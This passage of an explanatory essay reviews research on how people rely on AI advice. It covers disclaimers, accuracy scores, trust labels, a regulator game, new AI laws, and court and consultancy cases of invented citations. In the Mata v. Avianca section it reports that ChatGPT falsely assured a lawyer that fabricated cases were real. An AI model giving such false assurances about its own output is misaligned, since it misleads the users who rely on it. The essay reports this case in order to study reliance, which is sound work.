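A disclaimer had a better result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 Americans two kinds of problem: answering difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, and estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

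Bo and colleagues combined the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed into a ratio. They divided how often people followed the AI when it would help them by how often they followed it when it wouldn't. A ratio of 1 means people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. In the earlier example of the reassuring badge, the user's ratio would fall from 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 to 0.9/0.8 = 1.13, although her accuracy rose slightly.

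On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, as people followed wrong advice less often and right advice more often. On the jar questions, it made people move less towards the AI's estimate but didn't help them distinguish good estimates from bad ones. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve accuracy on either task. Each task had only two questions, so the higher ratio may be specific to the two logic questions used.

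It's hard to say why this disclaimer worked on one task when other notices have failed. It appeared at the end of the advice itself and gave readers an instruction, whereas "can make mistakes" only states a fact. Participants could also follow the instruction because the logic questions included everything they needed to check the answer, whereas nobody can verify the number of chickpeas in a photograph. If the disclaimer worked because participants could check the answer, the same reminder would do little for the man with the bad back unless he also had a leaflet or a working link to check.

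### Placement, habit and specific warnings

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found no statistically significant difference in reported influence between more and less prominent disclaimers. The study asked 52 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much a disclaimer on short texts about finance, medicine and AI had influenced them. The average was 3.23 for small print at the end, 3.40 for bold print at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top. Texts with no disclaimer averaged 3.12. People can't have been influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, so the question probably measured very little.

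One of Todkar's participants said that the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This is only one comment, but it shows how a warning could backfire. In terms of Liao and Sundar's model, the participant took the warning as a cue that the AI was honest.

A permanent notice may also lose its effect over time. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) cites research by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people quickly got used to repeated, uniform warnings. Bo and colleagues expect people to get used to their disclaimer too, and think it may work best for new users or occasionally used tools. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of using a chatbot, so they don't show how quickly the effect fades there.

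O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* reports that companies have removed many of the warnings that used to appear in medical answers. The research behind the article, summarised in EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and other developers on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. Only about 1% of the outputs from 2025 included a statement that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, and advice to see a doctor did not count as such a statement.

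Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell that removing the warnings would make people worry less about false medical advice and use the products more. The experiments give some reason to doubt that the warnings protected many people. But the one disclaimer that improved reliance appeared with each piece of advice, as these medical warnings did, so permanent notices elsewhere on the page may not adequately replace them.

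Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. One would expect this, since a general warning, like a logo, is the same for every answer.

More specific information looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues that the review describes, people who read where an AI system tended to fail became better at noticing its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. The pharmacy could likewise warn customers that its assistant often misses interactions between painkillers and blood-pressure tablets. The man would then have a reason to doubt this answer but could still trust the assistant about opening hours.

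### When it pays to delegate

A general accuracy score can help people choose which system to use and whether to use one at all, but it can't identify which answers are wrong. Its value depends on how many systems are bad and how well the user would do without one.

In a hypothetical example, good systems are right 90% of the time, bad ones 40%, and the user 60%. If she can't tell the systems apart, she can only delegate to one at random. When half of them are bad, delegating gives her a 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% chance of being right, so she should delegate. When 70% are bad, the chance is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%, so she should decide for herself. The two options are equally accurate when 60% are bad.

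The threshold depends on the user's own accuracy. Someone who is right a share *u* of the time should delegate blindly only if the share of bad systems is below (0.9 − *u*)/0.5. That is 80% for a novice who is right half the time and 20% for an expert who is right 80% of the time, so the same market can be worth using for the novice but not for the expert.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 systems are good and 70 are bad, and that companies publish test scores. All 30 good systems score high, but so do 20 of the bad ones, perhaps because the test questions were too easy. A user who picks at random from the 50 high-scoring systems has a 60% chance of getting a good one.

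| What the user knows | Best choice | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 70% of systems are bad | Decide alone | 60% |
| Each system's test score | Pick a system with a high score | 70% |
| Each system's true quality | Pick a good system | 90% |

The score is valuable although four in ten of the high-scoring systems are bad, because it rules out 50 of the 70 bad ones. (The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that she can't tell which questions she would get right herself.)

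### Choosing among systems of hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people behave in a market where they can't easily tell good AI systems from bad ones. The idea comes from the economics of used cars, where buyers can't tell good cars from "lemons". Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer and learned after each decision whether it was right.

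Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants didn't know how many, and a new set of ten replaced the old one after every decision, so they couldn't find a good system and stay with it. The groups also had different information:

- No disclosure: only the systems' names.
- Partial disclosure: an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones had a score of about 90%. The other bad ones had about 65%.
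- Full disclosure: the accuracy score and the quality of the data behind the system, which together identified every good system. Only one group of 30 people had this, in the market with nine bad systems.

The scores represented performance on a test, and a system with a 90% score could be right only 15% of the time in the experiment. This can happen in practice when the test questions differ from the ones users ask.

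The accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems. The table shows how often participants who delegated chose a bad one. Its last column gives the rate for picking at random among high-scoring systems.

| Bad systems in the market | Names only | With accuracy score | Random pick among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

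In the middle market, participants used the score about as well as possible. Erlei and colleagues say participants chose bad systems 15 percentage points too often there, but this seems to overlook that two of the six high-scoring systems were bad. In the first market, participants did better than the score alone should have allowed, and it's unclear how.

With the score, participants got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten in the market with three bad systems and 0.8 more in the market with six. In the market with nine, the improvement was not statistically significant. Three of the four high-scoring systems in that market were bad, so a random pick among them would be right only about a third of the time.

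The score did not significantly change how often people delegated. Across the groups with no or partial disclosure, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. Delegation fell as the number of bad systems rose, but by far too little. Without full information, people should almost never have delegated when nine systems were bad, and most should have delegated nearly everything when three were. Participants learned little over the 30 decisions, although they found out the result of each one.

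With full disclosure, participants usually avoided bad systems, but they still made many decisions without any system. They chose a bad system in only 7.7% of the cases they delegated. However, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always have found a system that was right 90% of the time. Earlier studies suggest that people get 50% to 60% right on these tasks, so participants lost coins by answering themselves. Erlei and colleagues put the average loss at 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30.

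These participants underrelied on the good systems even though they had all the information they needed. In the invented example, a user who knew which systems were good but delegated only 58% of her decisions would be right 77% of the time instead of 90%. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate their own judgement or want to stay in control. The market may also have put people off, since nine of the ten systems on the screen were bad and participants had to look for the good one each time. With only 30 people in a single market, the experiment can't separate these explanations, and the 58% figure is a rough estimate.

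### Learning accuracy from experience

If companies don't publish accuracy scores, users might still learn from experience how good a chatbot is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that this depends on whether people learn the right answers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for in each conversation. In the first four, this was the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth tested how much the chatbot could still influence participants.

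When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference that was not significant. People relied heavily on the chatbot at first and reduced their reliance only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so trust in a good chatbot had less room to rise than trust in a bad one had to fall.

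Without feedback, participants didn't respond even to the difference between a chatbot that had always been right and one that had always been wrong, which should be much easier to detect than a difference between 93% and 85%. The record covered only five conversations, and people might notice a bad chatbot after months of use. But users seldom find out whether an answer about medicines was right, so a published score may be their only way to learn how accurate a chatbot is on such questions.

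Such a score can still mislead, as the bad systems with 90% scores in Erlei and colleagues' study show. The man with the bad back would need to know who ran the test, because companies have an incentive to publish only their good results.

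## Certification, audits and regulation

A company that wants people to believe its test results can have an outside organization check them and then display a seal. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might carry a green badge that reads "Certified trustworthy AI". A customer with back pain could then rely on the badge instead of judging the chatbot himself, but he would have to trust whoever awarded it, and he probably knows even less about them than about the chatbot.

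### What a seal depends on

A seal is good evidence only if a standard specifies what the product must do, an auditor checks that the product does it, and companies that fail face some sanction. The user also has to recognise the seal and know roughly what it means.

The non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative developed the Digital Trust Label, a certification label for which companies volunteer to be audited. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Outside auditors check a company's product against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A separate committee then reviews the auditors' report, and the company has to fix any faults. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

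Even a careful certification scheme may leave out what users care about most. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label, and one wanted to know whether the AI was right 99% of the time or 80%, which the label didn't show. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. Shoppers also misread early web seals. Tausch and colleagues cite research in which a seal about a website's business and security practices raised people's expectations of the site's products.

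An auditor may lack independence or information. A company's own auditors can see everything but rarely publish what they find, while trade secrets may keep outside auditors from seeing enough. The interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they check, but professionals disagree more about independence. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay et al., 2025) reports interviews with 16 people, most of whom used or built AI at work. They cared about the credibility of whoever issued a label but were divided over whether companies could certify themselves.

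Sanctions can fail too. A provider can replace its model the week after an audit, and losing a label does a company little harm if customers don't notice. If the scheme is voluntary, a company with a bad product can choose not to apply.

Finally, users may not recognise the seal. One of the Swiss interviewees complained that organic food now has 20 labels, so shoppers can hardly tell them apart. Users also can't easily tell whether a certificate exists. Tausch and colleagues gave the automated adviser in their experiment a certificate from TÜV, a German agency known for inspecting cars, although TÜV did not yet certify AI systems.

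A badge can look the same whether the auditor is strict or lax. In an invented example, 100 companies apply for a badge for their chatbots about medicines, of which 30 are good and 70 are bad. A strict auditor and a lax one both pass all 30 good chatbots, but the strict auditor also passes 7 bad ones and the lax auditor passes 35.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbots with the badge | 30 | 30 |
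| Bad chatbots with the badge | 7 | 35 |
| Share of badged chatbots that are good | 81% | 46% |

A user who picks a badged chatbot at random is very likely to get a good one in the first case, but has slightly less than an even chance in the second. If users trust the badge equally in both cases, they trust it too little in the first or too much in the second.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

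Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in both systems from 0 to 100, read about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

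Participants rated the systems first without the label and then with it. Some may have given higher ratings the second time because they guessed what the researchers expected, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. Even with the label, people trusted a high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one, and only 55% said the label addressed their concerns.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. In their first study, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI. On a seven-point scale, the label raised cognitive trust (belief in the system's competence) by 0.95 points and affective trust (its perceived benevolence and integrity) by 0.84 points.

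The second study, with 232 people, repeated this and added a fuller label that listed seven guidelines for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points and the fuller one by 2.63. It's unclear why the simple label had twice the effect it had in the first study, when the label and the fictional system were the same. Both studies recruited people through social media and direct messages, so neither sample represents the general public well.

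In the third study, whose 846 participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, the fuller label's effect shrank to about 0.8 points. The effect was similar for high-stakes systems, which assessed job or degree applications, and low-stakes ones, which recommended music or television series. In the Swiss survey, by contrast, the label had a larger effect when the stakes were high.

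The third study tested whether a label on one system affects trust in another. Each participant rated two systems. The second was never labelled, and the first was labelled for only some participants. Those who had seen a labelled system first reported lower cognitive trust in the second system (3.92 against 4.21) and lower intention to use it (3.03 against 3.32). The difference in affective trust was not significant.

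However, the researchers told participants that each unlabelled system "has not received a certification label". Participants could have taken this to mean that the system had failed an audit, when its maker might never have applied for one. Some of the 0.8-point gap between labelled and unlabelled systems may therefore reflect distrust of the unlabelled ones rather than extra trust in the labelled ones.

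### Red, yellow and green

People seem to react differently when a label is missing. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people from Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants with invented brand logos. Most of the products had a traffic-light label in green, yellow or red, depending on how well the product supposedly met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. The others had no label and no comment on its absence.

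Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose as the label went from red to yellow to green, and participants were willing to pay more for products with better ratings. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow-labelled ones. Advertising slogans made no difference. The labels didn't affect how participants rated the brands, although participants saw each brand with only one product.

The labels probably had such a clear effect because each participant could compare all three colours and had little other evidence of whether a fridge deserved trust. Apart from the label, they saw only a picture, a made-up logo and perhaps a slogan. Pfeuffer deliberately set no thresholds for the colours, so participants did not know what a product had to do to be green, yet they trusted green products more.

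Whether labels should be compulsory depends partly on how shoppers judge products without them. If shoppers assumed the worst, companies with yellow ratings would display them, and only those with red ratings would hide theirs. But if shoppers treat a missing label as yellow, the maker of a red-rated product gains by leaving the label off. Pfeuffer concludes that the law should require graded labels.

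De Almeida and colleagues' results suggest that a voluntary label can also harm companies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose that ten of the 30 good chatbots in the earlier example come from small companies that can't afford an audit. Even with the strict auditor, those ten are now among the 73 chatbots without a badge. A user who distrusts every unbadged chatbot will be right about 63 of them, but will never use a third of the good chatbots.

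### Null results and the tipping point

Other experiments have found no effect on trust, including a 2024 study of AI certification labels by Wischnewski and colleagues, cited by Tausch and colleagues. Wischnewski and colleagues explained the result with the idea of a trust tipping point, which Adam and colleagues had proposed in 2020 after studying seals on websites.

Later papers describe this idea differently. Tausch and colleagues say that a label stops raising trust once a system seems trustworthy enough. Fischer and colleagues say that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at both extremes. For systems that people trust very little, a label should therefore work well under the first account and poorly under the second.

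The Swiss survey fits the first version slightly better, since the label raised trust more in the high-stakes systems, which people trusted less to begin with. But someone who already rates a system at 90 out of 100 has little room to go higher, so the scale could explain some of the difference. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, people also had less cognitive trust in unlabelled high-stakes systems, yet the label's effect was no larger for those systems. Neither study was designed to find a tipping point, which would require testing the same label on systems that people trust to very different degrees.

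In Tausch and colleagues' robo-adviser experiment, neither a certificate nor a formal proof significantly affected trust or how much of an imaginary €100,000 people invested.

| Automated adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about quality | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

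Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence behaviour without people noticing, since people invested more with the verified adviser but didn't say they trusted it more. The evidence for this is very weak. Investments varied so widely that a gap of about €4,300 between two averages could easily be chance. Many people also chose round sums, so the median could jump by thousands if just a few chose differently.

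Participants felt they understood how the verified adviser worked better than the one with no information (3.30 against 2.95 on a five-point scale), although a proof of correct functioning reveals little about how an adviser picks investments. Trust accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested.

The wording may help explain why the certificate failed here. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". De Almeida and colleagues told theirs, with no such caveat, that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Perhaps people trust a seal less when they learn its limits. If so, some of the trust that other seals create depends on people not knowing the seals' limits. An experiment could test this by showing the same seal with and without the caveat.

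The table shows how much the effects vary. It gives each label's effect as a percentage of the trust scale's full range, so results measured on different scales can be compared.

| Experiment | Effect of the label on trust |
|---|---|
| Swiss survey, high stakes | +9% |
| Swiss survey, low stakes | +7% |
| MyJob, first study | +16% |
| MyJob, second study, simple label | +34% |
| MyJob, second study, fuller label | +44% |
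| British sample, fuller label | +13% |
| Certified robo-adviser | −3% (not significant) |

The British sample was the largest and most representative, so it probably gives the best estimate for a label that presents itself favourably. However, the remark about missing certification may have inflated the result.

Even the word "trustworthy" may affect how people see AI. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then judge systems that help drivers park, steer and plan routes. The two groups gave similar answers on 11 of 13 measures, but the "trustworthy AI" group expected the technology to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. With 13 comparisons, those two differences could be due to chance. The study also had no group that saw neither word, so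 it doesn't show what a seal would add.

### Seals and appropriate reliance

Almost all the products in these experiments, including MyJob and the grocery-ordering fridges, were imaginary and made no real decisions, so participants couldn't be right or wrong to trust them. The experiments show that a label can raise trust, but not that it helps people choose better systems.

To test whether audit seals help people choose good systems, researchers would need real systems of known quality, with seals from auditors of known strictness. They could then measure how often people chose a good system and whether people trusted the strict auditor's seal more than the lax one's. Like a logo or an overall accuracy score, even a perfect seal would only help people choose between systems.

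### A game with users, companies and regulators

A seal is only as good as the auditor behind it, so one has to ask why an auditor would do the job properly. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, study this with a game that has three kinds of player:

- Users either trust an AI system and use it, or don't.
- Companies either follow the safety rules, which costs money, or break them.
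- Regulators, who may be private auditors with their own interests, either enforce the rules, which also costs money, or cut corners.

(In the game, "trust" includes reliance, because users who trust a system always use it.)

The table shows what each player gets when the user trusts the system. The values come from one of Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, except for the user's loss of 2 from an unsafe system, which is an illustrative assumption.

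| Company | Regulator | User gets | Company gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows the rules | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks the rules | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Breaks the rules | Cuts corners | −2 | 4 | 4 |

A sale is worth 4 to the company, following the rules costs it 0.5, and the penalty for breaking them is 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding when people use AI. It pays 0.5 to enforce the rules and another 0.5 to punish a company that breaks them. If the user doesn't trust the system, nobody earns anything, but a company that follows the rules and a regulator that enforces them still pay 0.5 each.

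The players don't have to be clever. Each sometimes copies another player of the same kind who is doing better, so strategies that pay well spread. Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of companies that follow the rules, and *z* the share of regulators that enforce them. The average advantage of cooperating is then:

- For a user who trusts: 4*y* − 2(1 − *y*)
- For a company that follows the rules: 1.5*xz* − 0.5
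- For a regulator that enforces: −0.5 − 0.5*x*(1 − *y*)

The last expression is always negative, so regulators do better by cutting corners whatever everyone else does. As more of them do so, *z* falls towards zero, and companies no longer benefit from following the rules. Once more than two-thirds of companies break the rules, users do better by not using AI. Eventually, regulators don't enforce the rules, companies don't build safe AI and users don't trust it.

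Larger fines don't prevent this, because the penalty affects only the company's payoff. It doesn't change the regulator's choice, and fines that the regulator doesn't impose don't deter companies. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, the outcome is hardly better, because users keep trusting it even though companies don't follow the rules and regulators don't enforce them.

One of two solutions that Alalawi and colleagues consider is for governments to reward regulators that catch companies breaking the rules. This can work for a while, but regulators earn the reward only when there are violators to catch. In one of their simulations, which assumes all users trust AI, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of companies break the rules. When most companies comply, regulators enforce less, and companies start breaking the rules again. If unsafe AI does users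 more harm than good, no trust develops in their simulations of finite populations.

The other solution is for users to trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules properly then loses its funding, because people stop using the systems it oversees. In the example, it would get 0 instead of 4, while a regulator that enforces the rules would still get 3.5 if the company follows them. This gives regulators a reason to enforce the rules, which gives companies a reason to follow them and users a reason to trust AI.

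This works only if regulators can afford enforcement. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses money even when everyone trusts it, so it stops enforcing. Users who insist on good regulation then go without AI. If even unsafe AI would have been of some use to them, they are worse off than users who trust blindly.

The game assumes that regulators' reputations are public and accurate. In the label experiments, people had little chance to judge who awarded the label. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in their third study that an unnamed foundation had awarded it, and this was enough to raise trust. Users who trust any official-looking badge give auditors no reason to be strict. But the Swiss interviewees wanted to know who awarded the label and how, so some people might be more discerning if they had that information. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and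 commentators could help by telling the public which regulators are effective.

The game is a simplified model that uses no real data. It fits private auditors whose income depends on the industry's growth better than public agencies, which may receive the same budget however many people use AI. Its users can't choose between AI systems or complain to a politician. Still, it shows why a law with severe penalties may fail to produce either safe AI or trust.

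### Is regulation enough?

Simon Powers, who also worked on the game, has made a broader argument with other researchers. Powers, Linnyk and colleagues, in *The stuff we swim in*, criticise the idea that people will trust AI, and be right to do so, once regulators set rules and certify systems. They give several reasons for doubt:

- Technology changes faster than legislation, so a "law lag" leaves new systems without suitable rules. Courts may then take years to settle what the rules mean.
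- Governments and regulators have goals of their own, which may not match users' interests.
- Companies with high development costs may put income before ethics, and some make superficial or misleading ethical claims.

Their example of the first problem is the CumEx tax scandal, in which regulators found loopholes only after people had started exploiting them. They recommend educating the public about AI and strengthening universities and the media as independent voices.

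They also argue that trust depends on culture, knowledge, nature, technology and the distribution of power, which they describe as fields that act on people as gravity acts on particles. The comparison illustrates how a law may work differently in different societies, but they don't use it to calculate or test anything, so the case against relying on regulation depends on the reasons above.

Powers and colleagues accept that regulation works well when conditions are fairly stable. They cite the correlation in many countries between compulsory vehicle inspections and the number of road accidents. Drivers don't need to understand brakes to benefit from an inspection, and Knowles and Richards hope AI regulation will protect the public in much the same way.

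Some AI rules may also stay useful longer than others. A rule about how to build a language model could be out of date within a year, but a duty to report serious incidents still makes sense when the technology changes. Education also has limits. A course on AI might teach the man with the bad back to be wary of chatbots, but it wouldn't tell him whether the one he is using is right about ibuprofen, whereas a regulator could require tests of that. Powers and colleagues make a good case that regulation is not enough for justified trust, but it may still be necessary.

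### Laws that users can point to

Users can now point to several laws that apply to the largest AI developers. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, describes two in US states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

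A new Illinois law is the first to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

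These laws supply different parts of what a seal depends on. The Illinois law provides an outside auditor, and European law provides a serious sanction. Europe could fine a provider with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, while New York could fine it no more than $1 million for a first violation. Published frameworks are a weaker standard if each company writes its own, because an auditor might then confirm that a company had kept promises that were too modest.

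None of this gives users a badge to recognise. The laws also mainly address severe risks from the most capable models, not everyday accuracy, so a company could comply fully and still offer a chatbot that gives bad advice about painkillers. If people hear that the law now requires audits of AI developers and conclude that chatbots' medical advice has passed an inspection, they are making the same mistake as shoppers who took a security seal as a sign of good products.

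It isn't clear how many users know about these laws. Pfeuffer cites earlier research in which people often assumed, without good grounds, that safeguards were already in place for AI in areas such as healthcare and recruitment. These people may trust AI because they believe in regulation that doesn't exist. A new law would make their trust better founded without increasing it, and news coverage of the law could lower it by revealing that the safeguards had been missing.

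### Demand for regulation

Polls show strong support for independent oversight. In late 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults. The UK government had not yet proposed an AI bill. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reports that 89% said it was important that AI be regulated independently, and only 1% said it was "not at all" important. The poll also found that 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

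Parker works for the institute and argues for stricter rules. Some of the poll's statements were also easy to agree with. For example, 89% agreed that AI products should not be released "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". The statement included the delay but not what people might miss in the meantime. Nobody can prove, either, that a chatbot will never give harmful advice. Even so, support for independent regulation is so high that different wording would probably not reverse it.

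People who want AI to be regulated may not trust it more once regulation is in place. The closest evidence that they would comes from the institute's 2024 survey, in which 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points from 2022/3. But respondents were predicting their own feelings and could have been wrong. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors with experience of robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser, but in their own experiment certification made no significant difference.

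People who want regulation because they distrust the companies may also distrust the regulation. In the 2025 poll, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Someone with both concerns might strongly support an independent regulator but not feel reassured by the one the government sets up.

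Researchers could use the Illinois audits to test whether regulation creates trust. Before and after 2028, they could ask people in Illinois and neighbouring states whether they know about the audits, how much they trust chatbots, and which of a set of right and wrong answers they would follow. People in all these states will mostly use the same models, so if trust rises more in Illinois, better chatbots are unlikely to be the reason.

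## Failures of reliance in everyday use

Experimenters know which answers are right and can count how often people accept wrong ones, but everyday reliance on AI usually leaves no record unless somebody catches a mistake. Courts, governments and journalists have documented some of these mistakes well enough to show which cue people relied on, what they could have checked, and sometimes why they didn't.

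### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By 23 November 2026, he had recorded 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involved people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

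*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the earliest rulings, also contains one of the fullest explanations. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose client was suing an airline, used ChatGPT for research because his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He thought it was a kind of search engine and didn't know it could invent cases. When he doubted one of the cases it had given him, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the others were in the standard legal databases. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the court documents without reading the cases because he had worked with Schwartz for many years and trusted him.

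Schwartz relied on answers that looked like legal research and on the chatbot's assurance, while LoDuca relied on Schwartz. Either could have looked for the cases in a law library. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Lawyers have less excuse now that such cases are famous, but the cues that an answer comes from AI have also become less obvious. In November 2026, two High Court judges in London criticised a senior prosecutor for citing a case that didn't exist. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. Someone using a search engine may not have chosen to consult an AI, and may trust its answer as they have learnt to trust search results.

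A specialist brand can mislead users too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they look up documents before answering. Those were older versions, but Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include three American lawyers who cited invented cases that he attributes to products from established legal publishers. Each lawyer had to pay between $1,001 and $2,500.

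Checking whether a case exists takes minutes, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for it. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer. In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations, then filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Someone without a lawyer may find the case online but be unable to tell that the description is wrong.

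The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. But these figures leave 944 cases from before 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in the last days of 2025. If Charlotin dates cases by the decision, he must have kept finding older ones for months, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

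Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were many cases, all things considered. That is plausible given how many documents lawyers file, but the database can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many of those documents contain AI-written text. It also omits invented cases that nobody noticed.

### A consultancy's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also gave a false title for a real article by Terry Carney and, according to a journalist's enquiry to the department, cited the article for an argument it didn't contain.

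Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. After the analysis was finished, staff had used AI for two publishing tasks. They asked it to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete a list of sources and draft citations in the right style. A model can hallucinate a citation even when the formatting is perfect, but the tasks probably seemed clerical, with little risk of a serious mistake.

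The staff had the source list, and a library catalogue would have shown that the books didn't exist. They had also been trained to review all AI output against source materials. In September, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output but had not caught every error. In an October letter to the department, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Deloitte did not explain in either letter why the review failed.

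The department had a different cue, Deloitte's name. In correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that the department had expected the highest level of quality assurance. It had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but not for the citations. Rishniw said that when Deloitte first apologised for the errors, it had not told the department that AI caused them. A client that pays a famous firm partly to avoid checking everything itself has little reason to look up the footnotes. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the press to the errors.

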